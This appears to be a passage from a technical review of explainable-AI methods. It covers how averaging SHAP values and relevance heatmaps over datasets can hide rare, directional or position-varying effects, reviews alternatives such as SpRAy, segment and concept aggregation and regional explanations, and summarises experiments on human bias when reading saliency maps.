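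Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation, and both features of x₁x₂ then score 0.5, but the direction of the effect is lost. The function (x₁ + x₂)/2 also gives each feature a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5, so its bar chart is identical. Yet raising x₁ from −1 to 1 always raises the output of (x₁ + x₂)/2 by 1, while it raises x₁x₂ by 2 when x₂ is 1 and lowers it by 2 when x₂ is −1.

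### Strong effects on a few inputs

A small average can mean a weak effect on every input or a strong effect on a few. Consider the function

f = x₁ + 5·g·x₃

where x₁ and x₃ are −1 or 1 with equal probability, g is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and all three are independent. In the car example, g might indicate snow and x₃ the shape of the roofline. The SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ itself. The SHAP value of x₃ is 0.025x₃ when g = 0 and 2.525x₃ when g = 1, so its mean absolute value is

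0.99 × 0.025 + 0.01 × 2.525 = 0.05

A ranking would put x₁ far ahead, with a score of 1. But when g = 1, flipping x₃ changes the output by 10 and flipping x₁ changes it by only 2.

Other ways of combining the same scores give a different impression:

| Summary of the SHAP values | x₁ | x₃ | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Root mean square | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
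| Largest absolute value | 1 | 2.53 | 2.48 |

The root mean square gives more weight to large scores and raises x₃'s score to a quarter of x₁'s. Using the largest value ranks x₃ first, but this depends on a single input, which may be a recording error, and on the sample including a case with g = 1. Even the 95th percentile, at only 0.025, would miss the effect.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a large collection of small decision trees to predict the risk of death over twenty years. The data covered 14,407 Americans and 79 features, such as age, sex and medical test results. When the researchers plotted each person's score as a separate dot, instead of drawing a bar for the average, many of the tests had long tails, so a test with a low average score could strongly affect the prediction for a few people. These rare effects always raised the predicted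 risk. Many abnormal results seem to go with an early death, but hardly any with an unusually long life.

These dot plots show an effect's size, frequency and direction. They work well for 79 named features. A photograph with 150,528 input values would need a row of dots for each value, and the reader would still have to notice a short tail in one of those rows.

Averaging within groups can also reveal an effect that an overall average hides. Lundberg and colleagues grouped results by time period for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on the first year of a dataset of 147,000 procedures and applied it to the next three, calculating SHAP values for the model's error instead of its prediction. Two thirds of the way through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap had no visible effect on the overall error, but the error due to the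 "room 6" feature changed visibly at that point. Plotting errors by feature over time also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. The method needs the true durations, so it works only where the correct answer becomes known later.

### Pixels and words without a fixed meaning

Averaging relevance scores over a dataset combines scores for largely unrelated content when an input position has no fixed meaning. Pixel 37 may show sky in one photograph and a tyre in the next, and the fifth word of a film review may be "not" or "the". In a table, by contrast, the "age" column means age in every row.

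*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this loss with pictures of ships. The individual heatmaps showed that a network recognised some ships mainly by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average heatmap was brightest in the centre of the picture, which reflects where photographers put ships. It would look much the same for a network that relied on the water around the hull.

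Averaging hides a small object even more when its position varies between pictures. Suppose a network relies on a watermark that appears in 20% of pictures, in any of the four corners with equal probability. Each corner contains the watermark in only 5% of pictures, so the average map shows it there at a twentieth of the strength it has in a picture with the watermark in that corner.

Averaging makes more sense when the inputs line up, as in passport-style photographs, where the eyes are always in roughly the same place. *Explainable classification of goat vocalizations using convolutional neural networks* (2025) averages heatmaps for each type of goat call over spectrograms, pictures with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A given height always stands for the same frequency, so the average can show which frequencies matter. It can show which moments matter only if the calls also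 start at the same point and last equally long. The averages use the 100 most central calls of each type, which probably makes them clearer but leaves out the unusual calls, where exceptions are most likely.

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare maps of the same input and average the comparisons. Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, calculated LRP maps for 101 front-facing faces with 20 face-recognition networks. For each face, they correlated the maps from two networks, then averaged the correlations over the faces. Networks that had started from the same training data produced the most similar maps. This average is meaningful even if no two faces line up, but it does not show which parts of a face the networks use.

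### When every score is zero

In the examples so far, the individual scores contained information that the average lost. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a case where the individual scores don't help either. It examines whether a feature with a small mean absolute SHAP value can be dropped. This matters in practice because scientists in many fields select features this way. One medical study ranked 48 variables by this mean and picked 20 to predict physiological age, and a study of wastewater treatment picked 4 of 32. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that scientists are usually cautious, and use the ranking more to choose features for closer study than to discard the others.

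Their counterexample has two features and data that lie on a ring. The output clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. A smaller version, with only four possible records, shows how this can happen. The records are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common. The model's outputs are as follows, with those for the four real records in bold:

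| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| x₁ = −1 | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

On every record that occurs, the output equals x₁. For the record (1, 0), if x₁ is added first, SHAP fills in x₂ from the background data, where it is 0 half of the time and −1 or 1 otherwise. The average output is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, so adding x₁ lowers the average output from 0 to −1. If x₂ is added first, the average stays at 0, and adding x₁ raises it to 1. The two contributions of x₁, −1 and 1, average to zero. The same happens for the other three records, so x₁ has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0, and SHAP attributes the output entirely to x₂ even though x₁ alone determines it.

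This again happens because SHAP uses combinations that never occur, such as (1, 1). Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their examples with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The program required the scores on the data to be zero and maximised the difference in output between two inputs with the same x₂. A trained network is unlikely to have such outputs by chance, but a developer who wanted to hide something could choose them.

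The remedy is to also calculate scores for the missing combinations. In the *extended distribution*, each feature keeps its own range of values but varies independently of the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero for every input in this larger set if and only if the output does not depend on that feature anywhere in the set. In the example with four records, x₁ has a score of −2 at (1, 1), and its mean absolute score over the extended distribution is 0.5.

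They also prove a result for small values that are not exactly zero. Suppose that the output always lies between 0 and 1, and that a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution is at most ε. Then there is a function g that ignores the feature and satisfies

average of (f(x) − g(x))² < d²ε

where d is the number of features and the average is over the extended distribution. The factor d² makes the guarantee weak when there are many features. A function that always returns 0.5 already has a squared error of at most 0.25. To improve on that, ε has to be below 0.0025 with 10 features and below about 10⁻¹¹ with 150,528. The result is an upper limit, so the true error may be much smaller, but for raw pixels the theorem offers no practical assurance.

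The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately, so that every row mixes values from many records, before calculating and averaging the scores as usual. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the approximation that most people use. The bound holds even if KernelSHAP's scores are far from the exact Shapley values, with an extra term for finite-sample error.

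Shuffling produces many impossible rows. A shuffled medical table may contain a pregnant man, and a shuffled set of photographs consists of images in which every pixel comes from a different picture. The network's behaviour on such inputs may not matter, but a feature that affects the output only for impossible patients will still look important, so the test can keep features that could be discarded. When the score is small but not zero, the test can also lead to discarding a feature that matters. If real records make up only a tiny share of the shuffled rows, the average error over those rows can be low while the error on the real records is large.

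"Safe" also means safe on average. In the function x₁ + 5·g·x₃, the features are already independent, so shuffling leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Dropping x₃ has no effect in 99% of cases and changes the output by 5 in the remaining 1%. This is consistent with the theorem, but a guarantee on average doesn't protect a driver in snow if snow is one of the rare cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed to give an existing practice a sound basis, and they say that there are better methods for eliminating features.

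### Adding a direction to the ranking

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the SHAP ranking but adds the direction of each feature's effect, which absolute values remove. It selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs. The resulting table lists each feature's importance next to its coefficient, with a confidence interval. It also reports fidelity, which is the share of the variation in the model's output that the weighted sum reproduces, and stability, which measures how much the coefficients change when the user resamples the data.

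For x₁x₂, the table would show an importance of 0.5 for both features, coefficients of zero and a fidelity of zero. A reader would learn that both features matter and that neither has a consistent direction. For (x₁ + x₂)/2, the importances are the same but the coefficients are positive and the fidelity is 1, so the table distinguishes two functions whose bar charts are identical. For x₁ + 5·g·x₃, the fidelity would be about 0.80. A reader would know that the weighted sum misses about a fifth of the variation, but not which inputs are responsible.

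Kim and colleagues first tested the table on artificial data with known effects. More than half of the selected features had no clear direction, and the rank correlation between importance and coefficient size was only 0.46, but the table gave the correct sign for every feature with a true linear effect. On seven real datasets modelled with random forests, fidelity ranged from about 0.40 for bicycle rentals to 0.98 for power plant output. In the bicycle data, 36% of the selected features had a confidence interval that included zero. For Californian house prices, fidelity was fairly high, at about 0.8, but the coefficients changed a great deal under resampling, so a good result on one check does not guarantee a good result on the other.

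The method assumes that a single weighted sum is a reasonable summary of the whole dataset. Its confidence intervals are calculated as if the user had chosen the selected features in advance, so they do not account for uncertainty in the ranking. Because the ranking comes first, a feature with a rare but strong effect may never enter the table.

### Grouping similar maps

Instead of averaging all the maps, one can first sort them into groups that look alike. Lapuschkin and colleagues call their version spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It has four steps:

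1. Calculate an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside and few between them. This is spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to estimate how clearly the groups separate, and show the distinct ones to a person. A large jump between one eigenvalue and the next indicates well-separated groups.

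The best-known result comes from an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors and trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. But about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the lower left corner naming their source, and heatmaps showed that the classifier relied mainly on this tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from people.

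SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four groups according to what the classifier relied on. In one group it relied on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other equestrian surroundings. In the other two, one of portrait-oriented pictures and one of landscape-oriented pictures, it relied on the source tag. Averaging the relevance maps for all the horse pictures would have blended these four strategies.

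Researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so the horse example mainly shows that SpRAy can recover a known problem. A second finding is better evidence of its value. The neural network needed square images, so the developers had padded the borders of the photographs. For aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, but SpRAy revealed it. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

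The two groups for a single tag point to a limitation of SpRAy, which compares maps position by position and so treats the same object in two places as two strategies. A watermark that could appear anywhere would be split across many groups or go unnoticed within them. Other features have no specific position. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) mentions slight changes in colour or brightness between medical scanners, which spread over the whole image and leave no distinct spot on a heatmap.

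The result also depends on how the scores are clustered and displayed. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which presents tools for this kind of analysis and repeats the horse example with them, notes that some choices give more insight than others, depending on the problem. A group needs enough members to stand out, so a strategy the network uses on one image in ten thousand will probably not form one. Someone also has to look at each group and decide what its members have in common.

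### Averaging over named segments

If position is the problem, the scores can be averaged over objects instead. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a second network to divide each picture into named segments, such as "eyes", "mane" and "hooves". The score of a segment is the absolute value of its average relevance per pixel:

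|āₛ| = |(1/Zₛ) Σ Rₚ|

where the sum covers the Zₛ pixels p in segment s. The scores for "mane" can then be averaged over all the pictures, wherever the mane happens to be.

Many segments are missing from some pictures, so their average scores depend on how these gaps are treated. Relative aggregation, as Hinns and Martens call it, averages a segment's score only over the pictures that contain it, while absolute aggregation counts a missing segment as zero. In one of their experiments, a watermark scored 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051 by the relative method. If the watermark were in only 20% of pictures and the mane in all of them, the absolute method would reduce the watermark's score to 0.0027, below the mane's. Relative aggregation therefore handles rare dependence well, provided that the rare condition is the presence of a visible object with a name.

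In the main experiment, Hinns and Martens trained several networks on photographs of horses and zebras, varying the share of zebra pictures with a watermark in a random corner. The watermark already ranked high among the segments when 15% of the zebra pictures had one. Comparing accuracy on test pictures with and without watermarks was a less sensitive test. At 25%, the two accuracies differed by only 3.6 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the difference reached 50 points because the network used only the watermark.

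This is a good result for a shortcut whose position varies, but the test was easier than a real search. Every picture used to calculate the segment scores contained a watermark, and "watermark" was one of the twelve names the researchers gave the segmentation network. An evaluator who did not suspect a watermark might not have included that name. The method can run without a list of names, but then what counts as an object depends on the segmentation network.

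A second test used pictures of people climbing, diving or fishing, with no shortcut added. The training pictures nearly always showed each activity in its usual surroundings. "Person" came first in only one of six rankings (three activities for each of two networks), although a classifier of human activities should ideally rely on the person. The network with more varied training data gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock and water. The comparison is informative because it doesn't require a special test set of people fishing in unusual places.

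Positive and negative scores can still cancel within a segment. Hinns and Martens average the scores before taking the absolute value, so a face with strongly positive eyes and a strongly negative mouth may score close to zero. They do this deliberately so that segments with a consistent effect rank higher. Averaging per pixel also favours small segments over large ones with the same total relevance, so they also record each segment's total relevance and size.

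Text allows a similar approach. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain the decisions of a system that detects chatbots posing as customers. They label each piece of an utterance by its purpose, such as telling the hotel which area the customer prefers. Then they average the scores of words and phrases separately for each purpose, so a word can rank high when a customer states a preference and low elsewhere. For a new message, the system displays only the averages for the purposes that occur in it, which keeps the summary relevant to that message. The method depends on another model labelling the purposes correctly, just as the image method depends on the segmentation.

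### Averaging over concepts inside the network

Segments divide an image into things that people recognise, which may not be the things that the network detects. Concept-based methods instead use the network's own units. In a convolutional network, the neurons of a hidden layer form channels, and each channel applies one filter at every position of the image. Adding up a channel's LRP relevance over all positions gives one score per channel. The filter is the same for every image, wherever the object is, so averaging channel scores over a dataset is easier to justify than averaging pixel scores. To find out what a channel detects, researchers look at the images in which it received the most relevance.

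The averages are still only as easy to interpret as the channels themselves. Pahde and colleagues point out that several neurons may respond to the same thing, and that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, one channel responds to thin white strokes. It helps the network recognise safes by the watermarks in their pictures and pumas by their whiskers. An average over all classes would mix the shortcut of using watermarks with the legitimate use of whiskers, so it is better to average each class separately.

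Pahde and colleagues therefore also represent a concept by a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Their method starts from a few images with a known artefact, for example a plaster next to a skin lesion. Plasters appear mostly in pictures of benign lesions, so a network can learn to treat one as evidence that a lesion is harmless. From these images and others without the artefact, the method calculates a direction h. Every image x in the dataset then receives the score

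s(x) = h · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of activations in the chosen layer. A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels and calculates the direction again. This gives a list of affected images instead of an average, and it can turn a handful of examples into an estimate of how common the artefact is.

A high score s(x) means that the image probably contains the artefact. It doesn't measure whether the artefact influenced the prediction, so the researchers also describe a version based on relevance. The procedure also needs someone to find the first examples. Algorithms can suggest directions without labels, but Pahde and colleagues note that a person must then inspect them, and that none of them may match the artefact.

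### Regional explanations

The methods above group maps, segments or concepts. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, instead divide the inputs into regions within which the same features matter, and average only inside each region. Their test function shows why:

f = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0, and f = X₃ + X₄ if X₆ > 0

Relevance scores averaged over the whole dataset make X₁ to X₄ look equally important, even though only two of them determine the output for any single input, and which two depends on the sign of X₆.

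R-LOCO starts with a set of trained models rather than a relevance map. One model uses all the features, and each of the others leaves out one feature. For each input, the method records how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. It then groups inputs whose predictions worsen by similar amounts when the same features are left out, and averages the results in each group. A new input receives the averages of the group whose members are closest to it.

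In 50 runs with this function, Amoukou and Brunel measured what share of the truly active features each method ranked at the top. R-LOCO found 97%, LIME 53% and SHAP 41%, while the ordinary average over the whole dataset found 50%. On a harder function with products of features, R-LOCO found 67%, and LIME and SHAP each found 44%. R-LOCO reached 94% there when it was given the correct regions, so most of its errors came from the grouping. Grouping inputs by how much damage omitting each feature caused also worked better than grouping them by their values.

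SHAP scores low partly because of how a correct answer is defined. In half of the background data, X₆ has the opposite sign, so SHAP can assign relevance to X₃ and X₄ even when the formula for this input does not include them. R-LOCO is better for identifying which features are active for this input.

The regional approach should work well for x₁ + 5·g·x₃. Leaving out x₃ produces a squared error of 25 when g = 1 and none otherwise, so the rare cases would form a distinct group. However, a sample of 300 inputs would contain only about three of them. Like occlusion, R-LOCO undervalues features that can replace each other, such as two identical columns of a table.

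Amoukou and Brunel also compared the methods on two real datasets, measuring how much a model's performance dropped when they blanked out the features each method ranked highest. R-LOCO did best on diabetes data. On Californian house prices, it was ahead for the top three features and slightly behind a competing regional method after that. Grouping inputs by their SHAP values and averaging within the groups did no better than ordinary SHAP. Clustering therefore does not make averages more useful unless the scores already capture the differences that matter.

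R-LOCO fails on the function X₂ · sgn(X₁), where sgn(X₁) is the sign of X₁. When both features are −1 or 1, this is the product x₁x₂ again. Leaving out either feature produces a squared error of X₂² for either sign of X₁, so the grouping cannot separate the inputs where increasing X₂ raises the output from those where it lowers it. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed error to the description of each input. For this function, the signed error equals the output, which is 0.5 for both (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). These inputs therefore still have identical descriptions, although increasing X₂ raises the output for the first and lowers it for the second. Adding the signed error separates the two regions only if X₂ always has the same sign.

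## How people read relevance maps, and what happens to their bias in a summary

Whether an evaluator averages relevance maps or sorts them into groups, a person has to interpret the result. In spectral relevance analysis, for example, a person looks at each group of horse pictures and concludes that the classifier relied on a source tag. The relevance scores give only positions, so the reader has to work out what the network detected there and why it mattered. A bright patch over a car's wheel would look the same whether the network detected the wheel or just the dark shadow under the tyre.

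*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that a heatmap also doesn't show which question it answers. For a photograph of a sports car, one map might explain why the network recognised a car, and another why it chose "sports car" over a similar class. A reader who has the wrong question in mind can misread a map even if every score in it is correct.

In its draft standard, ISO expects bias to enter at this step. Psychologists and computer scientists have run dozens of experiments in which people use relevance maps.

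### Faithfulness and plausibility

A relevance map is faithful if it matches what the network does, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. A map can have either property without the other. Suppose a network recognises horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. A faithful map will highlight the tag, but someone who judges maps by whether they make sense will prefer an unfaithful map that highlights the horse, and will miss the flaw in the network.

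*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found signs of this habit in people who rated explanations of a language model's answers. They rated human-made maps above maps from integrated gradients, but only when the model's answer was correct. Before the experiment, the researchers had also considered a computed map good when it highlighted the words they would have picked, a tendency they call explanation confirmation bias. The ratings do not show which maps were more faithful, since a human-made map contains no information about the model's calculation.

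Even a map in the right place is a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at the original hospital and at two others. They tested whether they could detect wrong decisions by measuring how strongly each map was concentrated in a particular region of the chest. Adding this measurement to the network's own confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network, the relationship between the map's position and whether the decision was correct reversed between hospitals. No human readers took part, but a doctor who trusts a prediction because the heatmap covers the right part of the chest is following much the same rule.

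### Convincing maps from random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether relevance maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers in steps, from the output back to the input, until nothing it had learned was left. They recalculated the relevance maps after each step.

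The gradient map changed considerably, and so did the map from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map throughout.

For a photograph of a small bird, maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores no longer matched, and the correlation between the original and new signed rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Anyone who looked only at brightness would have seen a bird in both maps and might have concluded that both networks recognised it.

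The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the map of a white digit on a black background is therefore shaped like the digit whatever the network has learned.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The networks' integrated-gradients maps still showed the digits clearly enough that the researchers thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. Some relevance maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that doesn't use a trained network.

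*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images, because almost any map will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. This suggests that guided backpropagation can be useful on some tasks, although its maps for ordinary photographs remain suspect.

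Researchers still use the randomisation test on new networks. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that the network used the highlighted parts.

### How people misjudge highlighted words

A relevance map for text usually colours the background of each word, more strongly for higher scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read these colours as intended in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. Fifty online workers each saw 150 sentences from English reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that classified the sentence's sentiment. The researchers had coloured the words at random, and differently for every participant, so only a word's colour could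 indicate its importance.

A statistical model separated the effect of colour from other factors. Colour had by far the largest effect, so most participants had understood the task. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell for longer words. Participants gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. They also gave higher ratings later in the experiment than at the beginning.

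Some of their comments suggest how this happened. One participant noticed that a full stop was red, but could not see why it would be important and rated it 3. The participant was meant to judge what mattered to the model, but was partly judging what ought to matter.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 new English-speaking participants and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments. Sentence length and display order affected them in the two experiments with random colours but not in the one with real scores. The effect of strongly positive or negative words also disappeared with real scores, so the evidence for it is weaker.

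In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment using sentences from Wikipedia with 100 people, 64 of whom saw random scores and 36 of whom saw SHAP values. Word length, display order, capitalisation and grammatical role influenced the ratings in both groups. For the random scores, the F statistic, which measures how clearly a factor shows up in the data, was 581 for colour, 22 for display order and 16 for word length. People therefore read the colours mostly correctly, but the irrelevant factors distort their reading.

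The new question was whether the colour of one word changes how important its neighbours seem to people. In "New York", for example, a strong colour on "New" might make "York" seem more important too. With random scores, people's rating of a word moved towards the score of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase and the rated word had a medium score. If they did not form a phrase, the rating moved away from the left word's score. With SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Neighbouring words therefore affect ratings, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

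The participants in these experiments were laypeople, and professional evaluators may be more careful. But the distortions were similar enough across people to show up in the combined ratings, so adding more readers would not cancel them out. A list of words ranked by average rating would still tend to favour medium-length words over very short ones.

### Whether maps help people predict a network or find its faults

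Misjudging a colour may not matter if people still reach the right conclusion. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies that measured how well people performed tasks with relevance maps for images. Of the 47 studies that compared performance with and without maps, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% no effect and 29.8% harm. These percentages add up to more than 100% because one study could report different results for different conditions. Müller warns against reading much into them, since they do not reflect the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

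The task made a large difference, while the choice of relevance method mattered surprisingly little.

| Task | Result with relevance maps |
|---|---|
| Finding a bias or fault in a network | most consistent evidence of a benefit |
| Learning how a network distinguishes two similar kinds of leaf | benefit in both studies |
| Understanding why a network confuses similar classes | no benefit |
| Classifying everyday images | no convincing evidence of a benefit |
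| Classifying medical or sonar images as an expert | usually no benefit |
| Learning to classify unfamiliar images, with maps as feedback | benefit in both studies |

This pattern makes sense if a map shows only where the relevant parts are. Readers can see from the location that a network is relying on a caption or the background. But if the network confuses two similar species of fox, the map highlights the fox whether the answer is right or wrong.

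Maps can also make people too trusting. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw an explanation tended to believe the prediction was correct, even when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident about correct predictions, so the explanations contained some useful information. Müller describes a study in which maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes how researchers measure whether people understand a network. They biased a classifier using pictures of huskies and wolves, so that knowing about the animals was little help in predicting its answers. Participants saw five pictures with the classifier's predictions and then had to predict its answers for seven new ones. Maps helped, but people predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

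Finding faults is the use of relevance maps closest to a robustness assessment, and it matters whether people know what they are looking for. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested maps on several kinds of defect and asked 54 people to identify defective models. The maps could reveal that a network relied on the background, but they did not clearly distinguish mislabelled training examples from normal ones. A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), told only one of two randomly assigned groups of practitioners about possible shortcuts. It concludes that maps can expose a visible shortcut if the practitioner knows about it beforehand, but casts doubt on their reliability otherwise.

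This is a serious limitation because many people use heatmaps to find problems they have not thought of, such as the blue padding in the aeroplane pictures. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduces a way to measure how well an explanation method can detect an unknown shortcut, and concludes more optimistically that some methods may be effective. However, the measure concerns the information in the explanations, which a person still has to notice.

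*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a more recent experiment in which experts saw which concepts a model had detected and could correct them. Those who also saw relevance maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those who did not. With few participants, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Other studies ask people to rate the maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate whether a map gave enough information to understand a decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings measure plausibility. Müller notes that maps often increase trust without improving performance, so high ratings are weak evidence that an evaluator would draw correct conclusions from the maps.

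### Whether a summary amplifies the reader's bias

A simple model helps to test ISO's word "amplifies". Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose an analyst looks at heatmaps of cars and rates the importance of the wheels from 1 to 7. Each reading is

reading = truth + bias + noise

The truth is the rating that a perfectly informed and impartial reader would give. The bias is 0.2, because this analyst expects to see wheels. The noise is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5.

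In a single reading, the noise hides the bias. If the analyst averages n readings, the bias stays at 0.2 but the standard error shrinks to 0.5/√n:

| Number of readings | Bias | Standard error | Bias divided by standard error | Chance that a 95% confidence interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 93% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 2% |

The mean of 100 readings is on average four standard errors too high. Its 95% confidence interval contains the true value only 2% of the time, because the interval's width reflects the noise and not the bias.

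Averaging 100 readings does not increase the bias, and it reduces the typical error from 0.54 to 0.21, a factor of about 2.6. But the standard error shrinks by a factor of ten, so the analyst's confidence increases much more than the accuracy. For a plain average of all the readings, "amplifies" is therefore reasonable if it refers to the weight people give to a biased result, but wrong if it refers to the bias itself.

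### Choosing maps and stopping early

The bias does grow if the analyst chooses which maps to include. Suppose the analyst reads 100 maps but keeps only the 50 with the highest readings, because they seem to show the wheels most clearly. The average is then about 0.6 too high, three times the original bias. If the analyst reports only the ten highest readings, the average is about 1.1 too high. Even an analyst with no initial bias would get an average 0.4 too high by keeping only the 50 highest readings.

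Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose the analyst stops after one map if the reading is above their long-run average, and otherwise reads a second map and reports the mean of the two. A high first reading then counts in full, while a low one counts only half. The expected error rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

ISO's draft describes analysing every input in the dataset, so the analyst wouldn't have to choose which ones to examine. But reading 10,000 heatmaps at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, so in practice people look at a selection. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues that this selection is crucial to whether they find a fault, and that earlier evaluations had mostly ignored the problem.

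Practitioners interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) complained that a few good or bad examples could be a real pattern or just noise, and that they had no measure of how much the cases they found mattered across the whole dataset.

In one study that Müller reviews, people with experience in machine learning looked for faults in a bird classifier. After seeing a few images, one participant decided that the classifier relied too heavily on colour. The participant then looked at other species to confirm this, but did not examine which colours caused problems or search for other faults. The participant may have been right about colour, but people who find an explanation that fits early on can stop searching before they find a more serious fault.

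### Reducing the reader's influence

Some distortions disappear when the display changes. Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured backgrounds with a bar chart above the words, which gave every word the same amount of space and removed the effect of word length. They also tried weakening the colours where their statistical model predicted that people would overestimate a word's relevance, and strengthening them where it predicted that people would underestimate it. This removed the effect of display order but introduced a different distortion related to word length. Most of the other effects remained in both displays. Ratings were also lower overall with bars and higher with corrected colours, so ratings from different displays are not directly comparable.

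Another option is to have several people read the same maps independently and measure how often they agree. The percentage of agreement can be misleading. If two readers each answer "wheels" for 90% of the maps, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two readers agree on 90% of the maps, κ is only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low κ shows that the interpretations depend heavily on who does the reading.

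A high agreement value does not show that the readers are right. If ten readers each have a different bias, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in their combined result is typically about 0.06. But if all ten overrate the wheels by 0.2, the combined result is still 0.2 too high, and their agreement makes the error harder to suspect. Word length causes this kind of shared bias.

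Readers who have a reason to prefer one network should also not know which network a map comes from. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* hid the network's identity from its participants and showed them the maps in random order. But readers who know nothing about possible shortcuts may miss them, as the 2022 experiment with practitioners suggests. A sensible compromise is to give all readers the same list of possible shortcuts without revealing which network, if any, has learned them.

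Predictions made in advance address a different problem, which is that people can easily find a story to fit a map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed research on networks that play video games and found 46 claims based on relevance maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that a network had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

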